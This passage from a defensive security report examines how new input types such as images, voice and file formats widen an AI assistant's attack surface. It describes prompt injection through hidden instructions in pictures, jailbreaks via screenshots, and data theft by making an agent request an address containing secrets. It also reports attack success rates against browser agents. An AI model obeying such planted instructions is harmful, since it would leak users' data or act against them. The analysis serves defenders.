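| Selectors | Find parts of the page | 8,611 | 15% | 0 | 0.00% |

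WebGL had the most recorded flaws, though almost no site needed it, while DOM Level 2 Core had none and was essential to most sites. Larger standards tended to have more flaws, but the relationship was only moderate. CSSOM View, for example, had no flaws despite having more code than XMLHttpRequest.

Snyder and colleagues then built a browser extension that blocks chosen standards. It replaces each blocked function with a dummy that accepts any request and does nothing, so that most pages keep working. They tested two settings:

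| | 15 standards blocked | 45 standards blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Past flaws avoided | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| Counted code removed | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| Popular sites broken | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Less popular sites broken | 3.9% | 11.6% |

The second setting blocked three times as many standards but avoided only 38% more flaws, and it broke at least twice as many sites. Exceptions for individual sites made it more practical. YouTube needed three of the blocked standards, Google's document editor two and Google Maps one, and the rest could stay blocked. By comparison, NoScript, an extension that blocks all scripts from unfamiliar sites, broke more than 40% of the sites tested.

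The security benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Snyder and colleagues used the same flaw records to help choose which standards to block and to measure the benefit, so the blocked standards might account for fewer future flaws. They also did not observe how attackers would respond. The extension cannot protect code that websites reach without a script, including image parsers. A minute of casual browsing does not test video calls or other features that people use after logging in.

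Flaw counts also leave out the abuse of features that work correctly. *Security* (2023), a post on the browser blog text/plain, warns that the fullscreen function creates a major risk of scams because a website can use it to imitate something else. Snyder and colleagues list three past flaws for that function, but their list would not include a scam that uses it as designed.

### A faster route into the Linux kernel

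The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program that takes it over controls the whole machine. In 2019, Linux added an interface called io_uring, which lets a program send the kernel many read and write requests at once. Although io_uring carries requests rather than pictures or documents, it raised the same problem by giving programs with few privileges a new way to send complicated data to highly privileged code.

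Google pays researchers who demonstrate attacks on Linux. *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) describes what the company learned from the program. In the previous year, 60% of submissions had exploited io_uring, as had every submission that got past Google's experimental defenses (Google, 2023). Google had paid $1.8 million since the program began, about $1 million of it for io_uring attacks.

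The io_uring interface was about four years old by then. Google acknowledged that io_uring's developers fixed flaws promptly, but concluded that only trusted components should use it. The company disabled io_uring in ChromeOS, blocked Android apps from using it and began working to turn it off by default in one of its cloud services, as Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* reports.

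The 60% figure is better evidence of where skilled attackers would get the most for their effort than of how often criminals used io_uring to attack Linux. Researchers who can earn up to $133,337 for a submission look for flaws where they are easiest to find, and each published attack makes the next one easier. Developers want to know where attackers would focus before a wave of attacks begins, but the harm prevented is hard to estimate without knowing how often criminals used io_uring.

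The restriction did stop attackers from using io_uring flaws to escape from an Android app's sandbox, as Isosceles' *What is a "good" Linux Kernel bug?* points out. But researchers seem to have found another target. In a later version of its contest, Google offers a kernel with io_uring switched off. The newer release also switches off nftables, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. The contest rules don't give a reason, but most likely too many submissions had begun to rely on nftables.

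### Popular features that caused no wave

Macros, AutoRun, iMessage and io_uring are well known because attackers or researchers succeeded in exploiting them. File formats that caused no trouble rarely get written about, so estimating the risk of new features from the well-known cases alone would overstate it.

The browser study is the exception because it covers every standard in its sample, including those with no recorded flaws. Of the 74 standards, 39 had at least one recorded flaw, so a new browser feature had roughly even odds of having a known flaw within a few years. Only 27 had a flaw rated high or severe, according to a count from the study's table. Five standards (WebGL, Web Workers, WebRTC, canvas and SVG) account for nearly half of the recorded links between flaws and standards.

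This base rate is limited because a known flaw doesn't necessarily lead to widespread attacks, and a standard with no known flaws may have received little scrutiny. Many standards were also little used, so their flaws had fewer chances to surface. The companion study, *Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web* (2016), found that the 10,000 most popular websites never used more than half of the browser functions available to them.

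Selectors is a better example of a harmless addition, because 86% of the sites used it and it had no recorded flaws. It also had almost no code of its own, because browsers already had to find parts of a page to apply colors and fonts, and the standard mainly gave scripts a convenient way to request the same work. The closest parallel in an AI assistant is a sketch canvas added to a product that already accepts picture uploads.

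Web Storage, which lets a site save data in the browser, is a less clear case. More than three quarters of the sites used it, and it had no recorded flaws either, but three academic papers describe attacks that rely on it.

### Lessons for AI inputs

The histories of Stagefright, FORCEDENTRY and io_uring mainly involve mistakes in ordinary code, so their lessons apply directly to the parsers in an AI product. They support dropping unneeded formats and sandboxing the remaining parsers, and FORCEDENTRY shows that software must also check a file's real format instead of trusting its name. An overflow check can block a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, so these cases are a poor guide to how quickly it might decline.

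Macros and AutoRun are closer to prompt injection because attackers used them as designed. Macros could act on a user's files because that made them useful, and assistants read the words in pictures for the same reason. Abuse of both features continued for years despite warnings, optional settings and antivirus software, and fell sharply only around the time Microsoft changed the defaults. This suggests that limiting what an assistant may do after reading untrusted content will help more than warning its users. However, the evidence comes from only two products, and much of the fall in macro abuse came before the new default reached most people.

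The Mark of the Web restricted macros according to where a file came from, so companies could keep using macros in their own documents. But files inside a container did not inherit the label, and attackers exploited this within months. An AI system could lose such a label in many more places. Software may extract a picture from a PDF, turn it into text, summarize the text and save the summary to memory, and each step could drop the label.

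Isolation only partly applies to AI assistants. Android's developers could remove a video parser's access to the camera and the internet because a parser needs neither. An assistant often needs the mailbox or the spreadsheet to carry out the user's request, so a developer cannot remove that access without removing the feature.

A lack of early attacks is weak evidence that a new type of input is safe. Six years passed between the first Word macros and the Concept virus, and AutoRun existed for about 13 years before the large wave of attacks that used it. AutoRun became more dangerous because people began connecting different devices to computers that already had it. Image input could become more dangerous in the same way when a developer gives an existing assistant access to email. Attacks on AI systems may not take as long to appear, since researchers were already demonstrating attacks through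 images and sound while those inputs were new.

Attackers' ability to switch methods affects how a developer should measure a restriction. The fall in macro attachments that Proofpoint measured resembles a test in which image attacks stop working after a developer disables image input. Such a result is true but incomplete, because the attacker may achieve the same goal another way. Measuring added exposure accounts for this. Disabling image upload may prevent few jailbreaks, because users can go back to typing. But it could prevent nearly all attacks by a stranger who can reach the assistant only through a picture on a web page.

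## When should a new input be staged or switched off by default?

Microsoft restricted macros and AutoRun only after years of abuse. An AI developer can restrict a new input before anyone attacks it. Large developers have sometimes done this by holding inputs back, offering them first to small groups, or launching them with some features missing. The case for restricting an input is strongest when strangers can supply it and the assistant can act on what it reads.

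### Image input to GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 to read images in 2022 but did not offer image input to ChatGPT users until September 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), early access began in March 2023 with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. The Be My Eyes test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. More than a thousand other testers used image input over three months.

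The Be My Eyes testers mostly reported mistakes, not attacks. One said the model had confidently described a menu item that did not exist. OpenAI also sampled requests from the wider test to see how often people tried to identify strangers, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs.

OpenAI studied attacks using outside red teamers and its own tests. It turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots, which comes close to a paired test because each picture had a typed original. On screenshots of requests the model should refuse, OpenAI reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate by combining extra training with a separate refusal system. It also ran OCR on uploaded pictures and checked the extracted words with its text filter. But screenshots of old jailbreaks cannot reveal attacks designed for pictures, such as those that split a word across several images.

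OpenAI released image input to paying ChatGPT users over two weeks and kept voice conversations off until a user opted in. In *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), the company explains that gradual release gives it time to improve its safeguards, and that this matters more for models with voice and vision.

### Voice in GPT-4o

ChatGPT's first voice feature was a cascaded system, while GPT-4o takes in sound directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it released text and image input immediately but held back audio, which it planned to release to small groups first (OpenAI, *Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024).

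OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the limits on the voice feature. The model could speak only in preset voices, and a classifier cut off any answer in a different voice. During the first limited release, OpenAI told the model not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music. A filter also checked transcripts of what the user and the model said.

Only the last of these limits applies to incoming sound. The others restrict what the model can produce, because OpenAI was worried about impersonation and copyright as well as jailbreaks.

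OpenAI tested refusals by converting its text tests to synthetic speech. The share of answers without unsafe content was 99% for text and 100% for audio. However, testers saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behavior, which tests with clean synthetic speech would not reveal. A developer relying only on those tests would have concluded that audio added no risk.

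OpenAI compared its results for one risk, persuasion, with thresholds it had registered in advance. Voice was rated low risk, while text slightly exceeded the threshold for medium risk. These thresholds applied to the model's ability to change people's opinions, not its resistance to attack, but a developer could set thresholds for attacks in the same way.

### Anthropic's browser extension

Anthropic released its browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, in three steps. The extension receives web pages as screenshots and can click, type and fill in forms using the accounts the user is logged in to.

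| Release | Who could use it | Test | Attack success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 | All paying subscribers | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models tested |

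The figures come from three different tests, so they don't measure progress on a single scale. The last two count only attacks the model encountered.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without complete protection. Anthropic chose testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and blocked financial, adult and piracy sites. Keeping the group small limited how many people attacks could harm, though it did not make the attacks less likely to succeed.

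For the November release, Anthropic published enough detail to separate the safeguards' effect from the model's. With the original safeguards, attacks on the older Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time. Changing only the model to Opus 4.5 lowered this to 7.6%, while changing only the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from software around the model, which a developer can update without retraining the model.

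The 2026 release widened access and relaxed a restriction. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension can now act without asking the user to approve each step, because a classifier checks every action first. Financial sites are no longer blocked, but Claude asks for permission before opening them. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a stricter default for organizations with settings enabled for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The extension is off until an owner turns it on, and even then it cannot open any site until an owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

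When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and run code, in July 2025, it restricted what the agent could do rather than who could use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the agent launched without access to ChatGPT's memory, to prevent attackers from stealing data stored there. Code running in the agent's terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

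The test results explain why OpenAI wanted these limits. When the agent saw pages as pictures, it ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to find and send out private data, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. These rates are for the model without the other safeguards.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Free accounts can use it too, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* reports. The mode is optional, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. These are its main effects, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*:

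| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only |
| Pictures from the web or in ordinary answers | May be unavailable |
| Deep research (long automated searches) | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, a shared workspace | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Connected apps, on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode |
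| Uploading images and files | Still available |
| Image generation and memory | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode still lets users upload images and files. It mainly limits what a successful attack can send out, whereas Apple's mode of the same name blocks many incoming attachments. Loading a picture can leak data because an attacker can make the assistant request a web address that contains the user's secrets. Using a saved copy of a page avoids this leak because no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

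If the supplier's invoice contained a hidden instruction, a user in Lockdown Mode could still upload it, and the model could still follow the instruction. It might report the wrong total, but sending the user's correspondence to the supplier would be much harder. Lockdown Mode protects the user by removing capabilities, so it does not depend on the model recognizing the attack.

Willison (2026) approved of this design because it removes one of the three conditions for data theft, a way to transmit the data. The design does little about the other attacks on a new input. A user can still try to jailbreak the model with a picture, and a malformed file can still reach the parser. Data may also leak through connected apps. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay on, and OpenAI advises against letting an app make changes that an attacker could see.

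OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels alongside Lockdown Mode to mark optional features whose risks, usually from prompt injection, the industry has not fully addressed. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) is network access in Codex, where the settings screen shows developers an explanation of the risk before they turn it on. Labeled features come without the company's standard warranties, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*.

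OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. This condition is sensible, but without a stated attack success rate, outsiders cannot check whether a feature has met it.

### Five restrictions compared

Developers have five main ways to restrict an input, and each changes a different part of the damage-effort calculation. In the earlier worked example, images on web pages added 10 points, 5 for the parser and 5 for the route into the model. The table applies each restriction to that input alone.

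| Restriction | What changes | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the input off | Its entry points disappear | 0.00 |
| Accept pictures only from the logged-in user | Effort rises from 1 to 3 | 3.33 |
| Convert pictures to text | Damage and effort stay the same, and the converter is a new entry point | Above 10.00 |
| Isolate the parser | Damage through the parser falls from 5 to 1 | 6.00 |
| Withhold tools while untrusted content is present | Damage through the model falls from 5 to 1 | 6.00 |

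Both isolating the parser and withholding tools would lower the score to 2. The last row assumes that a hijacked model cannot act or send anything out.

Conversion looks worst in this table because the damage-effort ratio ignores how likely an attack is to succeed. Conversion lowers that likelihood for attacks that depend on finely adjusted pixels, but not for written instructions.

Limiting who may supply an input works well against strangers but not against a user who wants to jailbreak the model. It also fails when a trusted person passes on a stranger's file. Isolation limits the harm from a malformed file whoever sent it, but it takes upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing the company's coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

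Withholding tools is the most useful restriction against indirect prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Before opening the picture of the invoice, the software could limit the assistant to writing one number in one cell. The supplier could still cause the assistant to enter a wrong number, but couldn't make it send an email.

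Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice. It builds on the three conditions in Willison's check (untrusted input, private data and outside communication) but expands the third to include the ability to change things. An agent may meet at most two of the conditions in any one session unless it has supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, which raises the attacker's effort. The developer can also remove its access to private data or stop it from writing to strangers, either of which lowers the damage. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might start by searching the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Suppose an agent has private data and can send messages, but reads only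 trusted text. Adding picture input would break the rule if strangers could supply the pictures, so the developer would have to give something up in exchange.

Different inputs therefore call for different defaults. A sketch canvas in an app that already accepts uploads can be on by default after a short trial to find bugs. Rare file formats should stay off unless a user needs them. A microphone that listens all the time should be off until the user turns it on, because anyone nearby can supply the sound. Pictures from emails or web pages can be on if the assistant only describes them. If the assistant can also send mail, it should be blocked from doing so after it reads such a picture, at least until the input has passed a test.

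### A release rule

Suppose a developer has an assistant that reads the text of emails and can send replies. The developer now wants it to read pictures in emails as well.

The developer starts with an inventory. They compare the software with picture input on and off, list the added parsers, and note that anyone who knows the user's address can send a picture. Based on this inventory, they immediately decide that the assistant will accept only the two most common formats and that their decoders will run in an isolated process.

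Next, the developer writes down the threshold before running any attacks, so that the results don't influence what counts as acceptable. The rule might be that the upper 95% bound on added exposure must not exceed 1%, with ten attempts per goal. Meeting it takes a paired test of about 300 attacker goals in which pictures reach none that the text control missed. If pictures reached even one such goal, the bound would rise to about 1.6% and the release would stop. Allowing for one such result would require about 475 goals.

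The developer needs a limit on the attack success rate with all inputs combined, as well as a limit on the exposure each new input adds. If malicious text already worked on half the attack goals, pictures might add nothing and easily pass the limit on added exposure, even though the product was already unsafe.

If the input passes both, it goes to a limited group, perhaps a thousand volunteers without sensitive accounts. During this stage, the assistant cannot send mail after reading a picture. The developer watches for parser crashes, attempted actions that do not match the user's request, and harmless pictures that the filters block. Each of these needs a limit too. One confirmed case of a picture causing an unauthorized action could pause the trial, while a few blocked holiday photos would only require a better filter.

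Developers should widen release in steps and test the system against new attacks before each step. Changing one thing at a time helps, because a developer who admits ten times as many users and restores the system's ability to send mail on the same day will not know which change caused a rise in incidents.

Last, the developer needs a way to withdraw the input. A switch on the server can stop picture processing for everyone within minutes, while an app update may take weeks to reach all users. The switch must leave the rest of the assistant working, or staff will hesitate to use it. If the assistant has saved a summary of a malicious picture, the picture's instruction may remain in memory after the input is switched off. The developer should therefore record which memories came from pictures and be able to remove them.

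### Small groups may attract no serious attackers

A trial can go well because nobody attacked it. Suppose each of 1,000 testers receives 200 emails with pictures a month, and 13 in every million contain an attack, which is the rate Nakibly and Babo cite for injections in web pages. The group would receive 2.6 attacks a month. If 1% of attacks succeeded, the developer would wait about three years for the first successful attack. With ten million users, the same rates would produce 260 successful attacks a month.

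A trial with no reported attacks is therefore almost no evidence that an input resists attack. It is good evidence about mistakes, false alarms and unexpected uses, which are what the Be My Eyes testers found. To learn about attacks, the developer has to recruit people to attack the system. For GPT-4o, 65 red teamers tested near-final versions of the model through the real iPhone app. A developer could also send harmless test injections to consenting volunteers, which would test the whole product in ordinary use.

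### Users click through warnings

Warnings and approval requests are weak protection if people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 hired testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

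The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. Still, the test setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

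This objection is a good reason not to rely on "Elevated Risk" labels or constant approval requests. It applies much less to restrictions that need no decision from the user, such as an isolated parser or a withheld tool. Where a person must decide, the developer should ask rarely and about something meaningful. Users of the same coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. The classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, so it should not be the only barrier to an irreversible action.

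### Some people need voice or images for access

Restricting an input may slightly annoy some users but shut out others. A blind person can use image input to read a menu or find a product on a shelf, and OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* puts the number of people who are blind or have low vision at more than 250 million. Someone who cannot type may depend on voice input.

The history of GPT-4 suggests that blind users can be among the first to get image input. Blind testers had it months before the public did, and their reports improved it. They also objected to a limit on describing people's faces, so OpenAI worked on a way to describe faces without naming anyone.

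For users who depend on an input, withholding tools is usually fairer than switching the input off. Someone who needs pictures described loses little if the assistant cannot send email right after reading one. Converting speech to text also keeps voice input available, although the model no longer receives the speaker's tone. A blind user cannot use a confirmation prompt that is shown on screen but not read aloud, and a spoken "yes" could come from a bystander. A confirmation button that works with a screen reader (software that reads the display aloud) would avoid both problems.

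### Rivals may not wait

A careful developer may lose users to one that releases everything at once, and those users would have less protection. In 2023, NBC San Diego linked ChatGPT's image and voice features to an "AI arms race" among chatbot companies. Anthropic cited the arrival of other browser agents as a reason its own pilot was urgent.

This is a real drawback, and a release rule that only one company follows cannot remove it. But developers can avoid much of the delay. They can release an input early with its most dangerous tools withheld, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, then restore those tools as the tests improve. Users get most of the benefit immediately. Developers can also do the inventory and the paired test while engineers are still finishing the feature.

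The argument is weakest for parsers. Users don't notice that a decoder is isolated when the isolation works, so a company loses little in the market by isolating the decoder before launch.

### A threshold met today may fail tomorrow

A good test result can quickly become outdated, as happened with Anthropic's browser extension. In November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. Anthropic later tested the same model, with the best safeguards available that November, against stronger attacks, which succeeded 16.7% of the time. A developer with a 2% threshold would have approved the release after the first test but rejected it after the second.

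The safeguards stopped the older attacks much better than the newer ones. On the November test, they cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the newer, stronger attacks, they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

Anthropic retired its original test after no attack in it succeeded against its newest models. That was the right decision, because such a test can no longer detect improvement or danger. The new test should keep the old threshold, even when the old results no longer apply. Approval should expire on a set date, or earlier if the developer changes the model, adds a tool or learns of a new type of attack. If the input then fails the test, the developer can again withhold tools or limit the input to a smaller group, without switching it off for everyone.
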